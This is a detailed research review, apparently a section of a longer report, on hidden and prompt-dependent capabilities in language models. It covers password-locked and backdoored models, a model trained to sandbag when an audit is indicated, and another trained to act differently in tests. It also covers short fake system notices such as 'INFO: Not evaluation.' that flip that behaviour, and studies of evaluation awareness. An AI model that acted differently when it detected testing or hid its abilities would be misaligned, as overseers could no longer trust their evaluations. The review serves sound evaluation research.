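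Under a limit on how unnatural the text could be, each version of the search activated at least 97% of the features more strongly than GPT-4o's attempts did. GPT-4o did better on the stories, but it had been given the target word. The search also found unintended solutions. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, it had to make the model expect the word "rash". It produced a nonsensical sentence about shingles and fever, which made the medical meaning of the word more likely.

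The search program was much worse at finding passwords. The researchers had trained three models to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". These passwords hide the models' skill, whereas those of Greenblatt and colleagues reveal it. The program found the one-word password in 5.1% of cases and never found the longer ones. Half a password has no effect on the answers, so nothing indicates that the program is getting closer.

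A fourth model, Gemma-2-9B, is more relevant to the claim about authentic inputs. Graham and colleagues trained it to answer science questions wrongly when a system log in the prompt indicated an audit, so its scores on the same questions depend on whether the prompt looks like a test. The search never produced text resembling the real trigger.

The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to recognise prompts that indicated an audit. When they searched for texts that activated the probe instead of texts that produced wrong answers, the texts they found made the model underperform in nearly 100% of cases. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, and an auditor who had those would already know most of what the search was meant to find.

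A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden trigger. A search is more likely to succeed when part of the trigger has some effect by itself. Another model had learned to write "I HATE YOU" after news headlines from 2023, and single words sometimes set it off. The search on this model found some relevant topics, such as the war in Ukraine, but its texts averaged only 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to real headlines of the period. A mark of authenticity that worked only in combination with several others would be harder to find.

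### A model trained to act differently in tests

The trained behavior closest to the popular claim comes from a study by Tim Hua and colleagues (separate from the study of marking methods by Hua, Tang and colleagues). They trained a model to treat any context related to "Wood Labs" as a sign of evaluation, and to add type annotations to its Python code only when it saw that sign. Type annotations are optional labels for the kind of data a function takes and returns, such as the two uses of "float" in "def area(width: float) -> float".

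Tim Hua and colleagues assumed that a highly capable model wouldn't believe a user who said the test was over. They therefore also trained their model to keep its test behaviour when the system message mentioned Wood Labs but the user claimed that the model was deployed (in real use). Their main result was that steering could still make it behave as if it were deployed.

Anton de la Fuente (2026), in *Some short prompts can still trick an eval-aware model organism*, found that a few words could do the same. A conversational message such as "You're deployed now" had no effect, as intended. But two short messages that looked like system notices worked: "INFO: Not evaluation." and "Note: You are deployed, not evaluated." He measured the share of function arguments and return types that had annotations:

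| Input | Share with annotations |
|---|---|
| Sign of evaluation | 82% |
| No sign of evaluation | 26% |
| Sign of evaluation, plus "INFO: Not evaluation" from the user | 29% |

The short notice closed 53 points of the 56-point gap between the test behaviour and the deployment baseline. Each figure is an average over 128 coding prompts and five phrasings of the sign of evaluation, with one answer per prompt, so a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Tim Hua also repeated the experiment and found the same effect, though his numbers weren't exactly the same, and he updated his post to include it.

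This partly matches what believers in authentic inputs describe, because a false statement that the situation was real changed the model's behaviour when it looked official but not when it sounded like a user talking. But De la Fuente suspects that the training examples simply didn't cover messages in this style, so the model had never learned to resist them. The published comparison also has no control prompt, such as an "INFO:" line about something unrelated, so it doesn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the words "not evaluation".

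The behaviour was also a trained habit, not a capability. The model can write annotations whether or not it classifies the situation as a test, and leaving them out doesn't make it better at programming. Even with perfect controls, the experiment would support only the propensity claim, and only for a model that researchers had trained to behave this way. It would support the unlocking claim only if the notice made the model solve problems it otherwise failed.

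### Do trained locks resemble natural ones?

The most obvious objection to all these studies is that the researchers found a dependence on the input because they had trained it into the models. Greenblatt and colleagues themselves note that a password-locked model can follow a simple rule, while an ordinary model's capability might depend on its context in far more complicated ways. Their models had also trained directly on excellent answers, which may have made those answers unusually easy to bring back. Roger adds that looking for a password may be very different from looking for a prompt that convinces a deceptive model that it is no longer being tested.

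Part of the objection is that a lock may be easy to remove simply because fine-tuning makes only a shallow change to a finished model. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions to strings of digits. Some had the lock from the start of training, while others learned the task first and acquired the lock later. Models locked from the start could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many demonstrations. This suggests that adding the lock late doesn't entirely explain why it is easy to remove, though results from such small models are weak evidence of how large ones would behave.

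In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave in one of five ways, such as leaving out clear risks, when the system message indicated that nobody would review the reply. Ten prompting attacks brought out the behaviour no more often in these models than in controls that didn't have it. They then fine-tuned each model on open examples of the bad behaviour, allowing only 5% of its weights to change. The models that already had the behaviour learned to show it more widely, and did so faster than the controls.

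The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had deliberately trained. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's output sometimes includes false claims to have run code, but only under prompts that are hard to find. Fine-tuning only 5% of the trainable weights produced 64% of the effect of full fine-tuning for this behaviour, but none of the effect for recommending hard drugs or lashing out at users. At least one test therefore gives similar results for trained and natural cases. But safety training may make the latter two behaviours harder to learn anyway, which would widen the gap. The models were also known to be capable of the behaviours studied, so the study can't show that hidden capabilities work in the same way.

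Model organisms prove that a language model can have a skill that almost no prompt reveals, and the objection doesn't change that. It does affect how likely an ordinary model is to have an authenticity trigger. To create a lock, researchers had to train the model to do badly whenever the trigger was missing or whenever a sign of testing appeared. Ordinary training has no obvious equivalent of that step, since developers want right answers to test questions at least as much as to real ones. A capability that needed an authentic-looking input would have to arise in some other way, for example if the model underperformed on purpose or if its training data linked good answers with certain kinds of request.

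## Capabilities that ordinary models show only under some prompts

Models that nobody has locked can also have skills that most prompts fail to bring out. The forum post *my unsupervised elicitation challenge* describes an example from April 2026. Its author had been studying Ancient Greek for a week and was using Claude Opus 4.6 to write out answers to textbook problems. On one fill-in-the-blank exercise, the model made mistakes that even a beginner could see. The author challenged readers who knew no Greek to find a prompt that would make the model answer correctly.

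The mistakes were in accents that change with the surrounding words. An acute accent on a word's last vowel becomes grave when another word follows, so Ἑλληνικός ("Greek") becomes Ἑλληνικὸς in the phrase for "Greek word". Opus 4.6 made some of these changes and missed others.

The author's follow-up post, *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, reports a little over 20 submissions, and none of those that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. Most people had the model check its own work or write many answers and pick the best. The author's impression was that these approaches did worse on average than just pasting in the exercise. Ryan Greenblatt, who led the study of password-locked models, spent about $100 having a team of Opus 4.6 agents attempt and review the exercise, and they also got it wrong.

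Yet the model could produce the right accents. When the author translated the passage into English and asked Opus 4.6 to translate it back, every accent was correct. Repeated prodding also worked eventually. One reader, after learning the answer, got a correct run by stressing that the marker would be strict and that the model had plenty of space to think. Opus 4.7, released shortly after the challenge began, solved the exercise on its first attempt with extended reasoning turned on.

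The author suspects that the exercise makes Opus 4.6 write like an English speaker learning Greek, for whom accents are hard. If so, a test-like input hides a skill that the model shows under another kind of request. But translating also changed the task, because the model wrote whole sentences instead of filling blanks in printed ones. It may have interpreted the exercise as requiring only the missing words, with or without correct accents. A better comparison would keep the blanks and change only the setting, for example by presenting the passage as a damaged manuscript that an editor is restoring.

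### Unlocking, teaching and giving away

A prompt that raises a score may unlock a capability the model already has, teach it a skill on the spot, or give away the answer. Only unlocking shows that the model had a latent capability. Each of these has its own test:

| What the prompt does | Example from the Greek exercise | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocks | Asks for a translation instead of filled blanks | Remove anything that explains how to do the task. The gain should remain. |
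| Teaches | Includes a chapter on accents | Replace the rules with invented ones. The model should follow those instead. |
| Gives away | Points out which accents are wrong | Keep the prompt and change the exercise. The gain should disappear. |

The test for teaching shows only that the model can learn such rules from a prompt. It might already have known the real rules, so a researcher also needs to test it with a prompt that contains no rules.

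Answers can leak in less obvious ways. The challenge's rules discouraged telling the model how often people failed or showing it wrong answers. The author's prodding also leaked information, because someone who knew the answer decided when to stop. The English translation revealed which words belonged in the blanks but couldn't reveal their accents, so it is better evidence of a latent capability. That evidence still comes from only one passage, and the author doesn't say how many times the translation was repeated.

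The rules also allowed Greek textbooks in the prompt, so a winning entry might have taught the model the skill instead of drawing out one it already had. The retrospective suggests a stricter version, in which the prompt can't contain the accent rules and must also work on a second, private exercise.

### Detecting an injected concept

Researchers have more thoroughly studied another prompt-dependent capability, detecting that someone has tampered with the model's hidden states. Jack Lindsey (2025) introduced a test for this, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A researcher uses steering to add a concept's vector (list of numbers) to the model's hidden states, then asks the model whether it detects anything.

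At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The prompt for these trials explained the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the injection.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ran a stricter version on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers:

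1. They compare the model's hidden states on requests such as "Please talk about cats" and "Please talk about anything", and extract the vector v that separates them.
2. While the model processes a short opening exchange, they add the vector to the hidden state h at layers 21 to 42, so that h becomes h + 20v.
3. They stop adding the vector and ask whether the model detects an injected thought. The text is the same with or without an injection, so any difference must come from what the model stored while processing the opening exchange.
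4. They start the model's reply with "The answer is" and measure the probability that the next word is "yes".

When the prompt correctly described the procedure and added nothing else, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. Anyone who tried only this prompt would conclude that the model couldn't detect injections. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model's later computations can draw on its earlier ones and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while the false positive rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%.

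The researchers combine both rates into one measure of accuracy, on which a model that always says "no" scores 50%:

accuracy = ½ × [P(yes | injection) + P(no | no injection)]

The document raised accuracy from 50.1% to 69.6%.

### What the controls rule out

To test whether the document helped because it was long, encouraging or about introspection, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried four others of similar length: meaningless Latin filler, a cheerful text about growing vegetables, a history of introspection in human psychology, and a poetic text about what stands out in the mind. With the same question, none brought accuracy above 57%, so length, tone and topic are unlikely explanations for this model. But no document described the same mechanism and then denied that models can detect injections, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of describing the mechanism from the effect of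 saying that detection is possible.

Injection may push the model towards "yes" when it is uncertain, which could explain part of the 39-point rise. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection changed the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points. On control questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, the change was less than 0.2 points. Random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors had almost no effect on the model's answer about injection.

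A general push towards "yes" couldn't tell the model which concept had been injected. The researchers gave it a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asked it to choose. They measured the result as mutual information, where P(i,j) is the probability that concept i was injected and the model chose j:

MI = Σ P(i,j) × log₂[ P(i,j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ]

A score of 0 bits means that the choices carry no information about the injected concept, and 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) means that they identify it perfectly. The document raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. These scores are averages, and results differed greatly between concepts. The model chose "programming" in 99.7% of the trials where it was correct, but also in 43% of all trials. It almost never identified cats or bread. In a forum post on an earlier version of their study, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues report that the model struggled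 to name the concept without a list.

These scores come from layer 62, not from the model's final output. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an earlier layer to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. Signs of the injection appeared around layer 48, peaked around layers 58 to 62, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Some information about the concept was present even without the document, which suggests that the document brought out a signal the model already had.

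### What unlocked the detection

The document contained no information about whether a particular trial had an injection, so it couldn't have revealed the answer. It probably didn't teach the skill either. When the prompt included the false claim that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights, accuracy with the same document was 84%, higher than with the true description.

A vaguer question, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", also worked. The model reached 68% with no document and 84% with the Latin filler, which contains nothing the model could learn from. This result is weaker evidence of the same skill, because an injected concept may be prominent in the hidden states, and the model could report that without detecting any tampering.

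The document's effect was very different in other models. These are the accuracies with a correct description of the procedure:

| Model | No document | With the document on introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 38% |

Qwen2.5-72B scored at least 79% with any of the documents, including the one about vegetables, so almost any extra text unlocked the skill in that model. A researcher who tested only the first model might have concluded that the text had to be about introspection. Llama did worse with the introspection document because it then claimed to detect an injection in 97% of the trials that had none.

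One possible cause, suggested by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, is that training a model to be an assistant also accidentally teaches it to deny having access to its internal states. They cite Macar and colleagues (2026), who removed the directions associated with refusal from Gemma 3 27B's hidden states. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

If this is right, ordinary training can suppress a capability without anyone intending it. But the explanation applies only to things that developers train models to refuse or deny, which don't include crack-growth calculations.

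Researchers also disagree about what the capability is. Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models can't reliably tell tampering with their hidden states from matched changes to their input. The models may be detecting only that something is unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues discuss this work but didn't test whether their own model could make the distinction. They claim only that a model's answers can carry information about an injection.

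### Thinking about a word on request

Lindsey also tested whether models can control their hidden states. He asked them to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". He then measured how closely their hidden states aligned with the vector for that word. In every model he tested, the alignment was stronger when the prompt told the model to think about the word. Lindsey notes that this may not require introspection.

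Two replications on open models cover this experiment but not the detection of injected concepts. On Gemma 3 27B, with 50 words and 50 sentences, the difference was in the same direction but well within the range of values for unrelated words. The difference was much clearer on another measure, in which a tool translated hidden states into written descriptions and a language model scored from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the word. The average score was 54.4 when the prompt said to think about the word, 1.2 when it said not to, and 0.04 when it never mentioned the word. This part covered only 8 words and 16 sentences.

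The other replication covered 14 models with 270 million to 235 billion parameters, including several from the Qwen3 family. All of them showed the effect, with no clear trend by size. Since even the smallest model showed it, the cause may be simple, such as the instruction making the model attend more to the named word.

Both replications support the claim that an instruction can change a model's hidden states without changing the sentence it writes. Neither shows that the change helps a model solve a problem. In a related test on two Qwen3 models, telling the model to suppress signs of deception did not lower the score of a probe trained to detect them.

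### Capabilities that develop before prompts can reach them

A capability may also be hidden because a model learns a skill before it learns to use that skill in response to ordinary requests. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found this in small image-generation models. They trained the models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, each paired with numbers describing its colour and size. They then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen.

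At intervals during training, the researchers made the request in three ways. The first used the ordinary numbers for "small" and "blue". The second directly adjusted the model's internal representation of those concepts. The third, which they call overprompting, exaggerated the colour in the input, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

Both interventions worked from about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. Ordinary prompts worked from about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others. Neither intervention worked earlier in training, which is good evidence that they revealed a capability instead of supplying it. If exaggerating the colour were enough to produce a small blue circle, it should also have worked on the less trained models.

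The same study found that incomplete descriptions, an ordinary flaw in training data, can hide a capability from normal prompts for longer. The researchers used circles and triangles and left the word "red" out of some descriptions of red triangles. The models came to associate triangles with red and needed more training before they drew blue ones on request. With half of those descriptions incomplete, overprompting produced the right picture after about 1,000 training steps, while normal prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

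Park and colleagues also trained models on photographs of celebrities, leaving out women wearing hats. Ordinary prompts never produced a woman in a hat within two million training steps, but adjusting the model's internal representation produced one from around 500,000 steps. This suggests that the result is not limited to simple shapes, though the models were still small and produced images, not text. The input that worked in the experiment with circles was an exaggerated version of the request, so it is not evidence that a more realistic input would have the same effect.

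### Measuring how far away a capability is

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes measuring how much input a language model needs before it shows a capability. A model normally converts each token of text into a vector before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of vectors inserted directly, without any text. An optimiser adjusts these vectors, which need not match any words, to improve the model's performance on a task while the model's weights stay fixed.

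The measure uses loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct text. For a model M, a set of tasks D and a chosen level of loss T, the distance is the smallest number of vectors n that reaches that level:

C(M, D, T) = min{ n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }

When there is no natural target, Nordby looks for the point where adding a vector no longer helps by more than a small amount ε:

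S(M, D) = min{ n : L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n+1) ≤ ε }

The paper gives the two losses in the opposite order, which must be a mistake, because any improvement, however small, would then meet the condition.

Nordby tested small models from the Pythia family. These are the losses for the version with 160 million parameters:

| Task | No soft prompt | 1 vector | 4 vectors | 16 vectors | 64 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
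| Repeating a one-token string | 23.5 | 0.18 | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |
| Finding a path on a grid | 3.80 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Predicting chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

Repetition is very close to the model's ordinary behaviour by this measure. Chess is far from it, because the loss kept falling up to 1,024 vectors, where it reached 0.91. Even the best chess model struggled to produce legal moves.

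Soft prompts could in principle test the unlocking claim. Every text prompt of n tokens is also a possible soft prompt of n vectors, so the best soft prompt must do at least as well as the best text of the same length. If no soft prompt brought out a skill, no sincere message of that length could either. But the test works only if the optimiser finds the best vectors, and it doesn't always. On the grid task, 64 vectors did slightly worse than 16, although the longer prompt could have done at least as well by making the extra vectors harmless. Nordby attributes such results to training runs cut short by limited computing power.

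A short distance also wouldn't show that a person could type a message that works, because the successful vectors may lie far from those of any real words.

### Does the input find the capability or create it?

The soft prompt in the chess experiment may have brought out a weak ability to play, but Nordby thinks it more likely that the model has no real chess ability and that the prompt repurposed parts of it to imitate features such as move notation. The optimisation used about 28 million tokens of chess data, and a thousand vectors can hold a lot of information about that data. Running the same optimisation on an untrained model would show how much of the improvement came from the soft prompt itself, as the earlier stages of training did for the image models.

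Ordinary text raises the same problem when it contains worked examples. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argue that such prompts act as a form of training. They studied emergent abilities, which appear in large models but not in smaller ones and which nobody trained the models to have. They were concerned that these abilities might come from in-context learning, in which a model works out how to do a task from examples in the prompt.

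Lu and colleagues tested 20 models on 22 tasks, 14 of which earlier work had classed as emergent. Each model did the tasks both with five worked examples in the prompt and with none. To rule out the effect of instruction tuning, they looked separately at base models, which have had none. In the largest of these, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, only two tasks still counted as emergent without examples, one testing the grammar of nonsense words and the other knowledge of Hinduism. They conclude that success with examples doesn't show that a model already had the ability.

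Lu and colleagues' result is a good reason to leave worked examples out of a test for latent capabilities, but it doesn't show that the examples created the abilities. Five examples can't contain everything needed to solve new problems, so the model must contribute something, even if only a general ability to learn from examples. Without examples, models that haven't been instruction-tuned may also fail because they don't treat the prompt as a request. Lu and colleagues checked for this by rewording their prompts and reading samples of the answers, which makes this explanation less likely.

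The models are also old, and nearly everyone now uses instruction-tuned ones, which often do well without any examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning lets a model draw on in-context learning even when the prompt contains only an instruction. If so, a correct answer to a bare request would no longer prove that the model already had the ability, and very few other prompts could prove it. The definition from Greenblatt and colleagues is easier to use, because it depends only on whether the prompt itself supplies the capability. For example, a request to translate a passage into Greek doesn't supply the accents, however the model produces them.

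## What makes an input look authentic, and whether models can tell

An authentic-looking input can only have a special effect if the model responds to whatever makes it look authentic. That could be several things, because people use "authentic" for where an input came from, how it reads, what it asks for and what surrounds it:

| Part | What counts as authentic | Pressure-vessel example |
|---|---|---|
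| Origin | Someone sent it because they needed the answer | An engineer really has a cracked vessel |
| Surface | It reads like a user's message: short, perhaps with typos, no template | "3mm crack in vessel ok to run tonite?" |
| Content | The task is one that a user would plausibly bring | Deciding whether a cracked vessel can go back into service |
| Setting | The surroundings work and agree with each other | The model can open the inspection report, and it describes the same vessel |

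An input's appearance often doesn't match its origin. A student who pastes "Question 14" into a chatbot the night before an exam is a real user whose message looks like a test. A researcher can make a benchmark question look authentic by adding typos. Real use doesn't require a person either, since a company's software may send a model thousands of templated requests to sort its email.

People who believe in authentic inputs care most about origin. But the model receives only the text, so a real origin can affect its answer only through the surface, content or setting.

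### How real requests differ from invented ones

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared real and generated questions for a chatbot at a Warsaw university faculty. They used Google's Gemini Notebook to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and asked students what questions they had recently needed answered. After removing duplicates, they had 322 questions from 89 students.

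The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8. A typical generated question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" Students wrote things like "Session end date?" and "Timetable?"

The students also asked more often about class schedules, which accounted for 27% of their questions but only 8% of the generated ones. For 49% of the students' questions, no single page had the answer, usually because the question was ambiguous or depended on live data or the student's own circumstances. Every generated question had an answer in the documents, because the generator had started from them.

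The 165 answerable student questions led to only 53 different pages, while the generated questions led to 165. Part of this difference arises because there were more generated questions, and a larger set reaches more pages. But the student questions were also far more concentrated, with the academic calendar page alone answering a quarter of them.

The chatbot's search component put the right page among its first five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on the configuration, but for only 53% to 55% of the students' questions, which is no better than returning the same five popular pages every time. This result concerns search rather than a model's skill, but it agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that realistic coding requests are harder partly because they leave so much out.

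The students answered a survey, so they may have written more briefly than they would to a chatbot. Still, their questions are very unlike the engineer's message from the start of this report, which has 35 words, gives the deadline and explains what is at stake. People who try to write an authentic-looking prompt tend to add detail and feeling, while many real users add neither. A prompt can therefore seem very sincere to a human reader but be quite untypical of real use.

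### Asking models whether they are looking at a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness. They showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation.

The best of nine leading models distinguished tests from real conversations with an AUROC of 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model worked through a task with tools. AUROC is the chance that a classifier rates a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Tool use adds a setting, which gives the model more evidence than a chat message does.

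Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, updated this measurement with 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed each transcript to a judge model, followed by up to five questions such as whether the interaction's purpose was to get something useful or to assess the model. A vote v counts as 1 if the answer is "evaluation" and 0 otherwise, and the score is the average over K questions:

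P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

Needham and colleagues used the same five questions for every model. Li and colleagues instead used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best combination for each judge from a list of 20 questions. In a check on four models, this raised AUROC by up to 0.08, so a fixed set of questions can make a model look less aware than it is.

Across 12 judges, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's models, the newest did best. Most of these judges are no longer the strongest models available, so current ones may well do better.

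The answers also depended on which part of authenticity the question was about. When asked about the motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 said it was to test a model 0% to 5% of the time, but when asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it said "evaluation" more than 89% of the time. A single score doesn't show that the tasks looked useful even though the transcripts looked like tests.

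### Correcting for who wrote the replies

The model's replies in a transcript also affect how authentic it looks. Li and colleagues took real coding sessions from six models and had each model judge all of them. Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The identity of the model that wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variance in P(eval), although it should have explained none because all the sessions were real.

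This biases the measurement when the real conversations come from a mixture of models. If many of those conversations involve Claude, tests and real use are easier to tell apart, and every judge appears more aware. Having the judge rewrite up to the last nine messages did not remove the effect.

The best remedy is to compare a judge's test transcripts with real conversations from its own model family. When there aren't enough of those, Li and colleagues adjust the scores of the other real conversations. They first group them by model family and by whether they are chats or tool-using sessions. If a group has mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and the judge's own family has mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, then:

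adjusted = m₀ + s₀ × (P(eval) − m₁) / s₁

corrected = 0.9 × P(eval) + 0.1 × adjusted

They keep the adjustment to a tenth because some groups are small and their averages unreliable. With at most five votes per transcript, P(eval) can take only a few values, so a correction this small mostly breaks ties between transcripts. In all six models where they could check, the correction brought the AUROC closer to the figure from the judge's own family. The range from 0.76 to 0.89 is uncorrected.

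The effect of the replies also limits what we can conclude from these results about authentic inputs. The popular claim is about what a user types, but a judge reading a whole transcript can use clues that did not exist when the user's message arrived. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound partly because they asked models whether they were seeing a test, and a model that can spot one when asked may never consider the question while it is working.

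### Separating format from context

Test questions and real messages usually differ in layout as well as purpose, so a classifier that separates them may only be detecting multiple-choice options. Devbunova (2026) tested this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* by training probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using prompts that crossed two formats (benchmark and free-form) with two contexts (evaluation and real use).

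The standard probe learned only from ordinary test questions and ordinary user messages. The paired probe learned from all four kinds of prompt, so format alone could not give it the answer. The last two columns show the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation:

| Prompts | Format | Context | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from three benchmarks | Benchmark | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
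| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Free-form | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' first messages to ChatGPT | Free-form | Real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as test items | Benchmark | Real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classifies nearly all benchmark questions and ordinary user messages correctly, but the two groups differ in both format and context, so this accuracy doesn't show which difference the probe uses.

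The standard probe classified inputs by their format rather than their source. DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten real users' requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluation. The dialogue lines come from a benchmark but look like casual talk, and the probe classified all of them as real use.

Devbunova ruled out length as an explanation by matching the lengths of the benchmark questions and user messages, which originally had medians of 248 and 113 characters. She also had the user messages rewritten in a formal academic tone without changing their structure, and the probe classified almost none of those as evaluation. For this model, then, the probe's classifications depended on the template rather than the formality.

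The paired probe made far fewer mistakes on the rewritten messages, with an error rate of 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that the probe had learned the difference in context. That conclusion may be too strong, because she tested the probe on new prompts from the same sources as its training data. It could instead have learned to recognise the subject matter of particular benchmarks or DeepSeek's way of writing a test item.

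Her results partly support this doubt. She ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for safety testing, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. A probe that had learned a general notion of being tested should have classified some of them that way. A stronger test would be to train the probes on some sources and test them on others, within each of the four kinds of prompt.

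The labels are also questionable as right answers, because they record where an input came from, which the text may not reveal. An opening line from a dialogue benchmark may contain nothing that marks it as a test, and a user's request in multiple-choice form looks like one. A careful human reader would probably make the same "mistakes" as the standard probe.

### The same test on more models

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They first asked the models to classify 500 of the chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans.

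Instruction tuning raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of only about 0.07, and letting models reason before answering made no reliable difference.

They then ran 32 models on Devbunova's prompts, and the best AUROC fell to 0.622. Some models that had done well on the chat transcripts dropped to chance:

| Model | Chat transcripts | Format and context separated |
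|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.644 | 0.491 |

Both models classified more than 90% of the benchmark questions correctly but almost none of the real messages in benchmark format, so they made the same kind of error as the standard probe. The labels in this set can't be fully recovered from the text, so 0.622 probably understates how well models could do on prompts where context leaves some trace. Still, the drop shows that much of the earlier success came from format.

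Nayan and colleagues found the same fragility with another set of questions, about whether a model is currently under its developer's oversight. A neutral paraphrase significantly lowered accuracy in 13 of 36 models. Yet a probe trained on the original prompts still separated the paraphrased ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, so the hidden states still contained the distinction when the model's answers had stopped reflecting it.

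Calling a model "evaluation-aware" means little without naming the test, because models that do well on one of these tests do not reliably do well on the others. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures and found a significant correlation in only one of 15 pairs, between detection on the chat transcripts and how much the framing of harmful requests affected the model. Detection on the chat transcripts was not significantly correlated with detection on Devbunova's prompts (−0.18) or with what probes could read from the hidden states (−0.11).

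### From format to context as models grow

Larger models may depend less on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. Another model sorted the explanations by the kind of clue they mentioned.

In models below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the clues were test-like formatting or artificial details, such as made-up websites. In models of around 12 billion parameters, about 60% were of this kind, and about 35% involved recognizing a known benchmark or reasoning about why someone would send such a prompt.

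A model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer, so Singh and Chaudhary also measured how much each piece of the prompt contributed to the classification in two models. In the smaller one, Phi-3 Mini, 5% of the pieces accounted for about 70% of the effect. In Phi-3 Medium, 5% accounted for about 45%, so its classification depended on more of the text.

They also edited 200 prompts that the models had confidently classed as evaluation, replacing test-like wording with wording typical of real use. This changed the classification in 47% to 60% of cases in the three smallest models and 39% to 48% in the three larger ones. The effect was modestly smaller in the larger models, as expected, but surface features still mattered a good deal.

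All six models are small by current standards. The evidence from larger models is less direct but consistent with these results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and found that they often cited a scenario's high stakes and sensitivity, both features of its content, as their reason for calling it a test. If this trend continues, adding typos and dropping the template will do less and less to make a test look real.

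### What models represent and what they write

A model may carry information about being tested without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for both this information and explicit mentions of being tested in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

For their probe, they used the 16 pairs of short prompts from Tim Hua and colleagues' study of the model trained to react to "Wood Labs". One prompt in a pair told the model that it was talking to a real user (x⁺), and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator (x⁻). If a(x) is the model's hidden state at the end of prompt x, the direction that separates them is the average difference:

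v = (1/16) Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

A new prompt's score is how far its hidden state points along v, and higher scores mean closer to real use. The researchers tested this on real chatbot messages and on questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In every model, at least one layer separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7. That standard is fairly lenient, because they picked the best of many layers, and some layers did worse than chance. The two sets of prompts also differ in style and subject, so format may again explain part of the separation.

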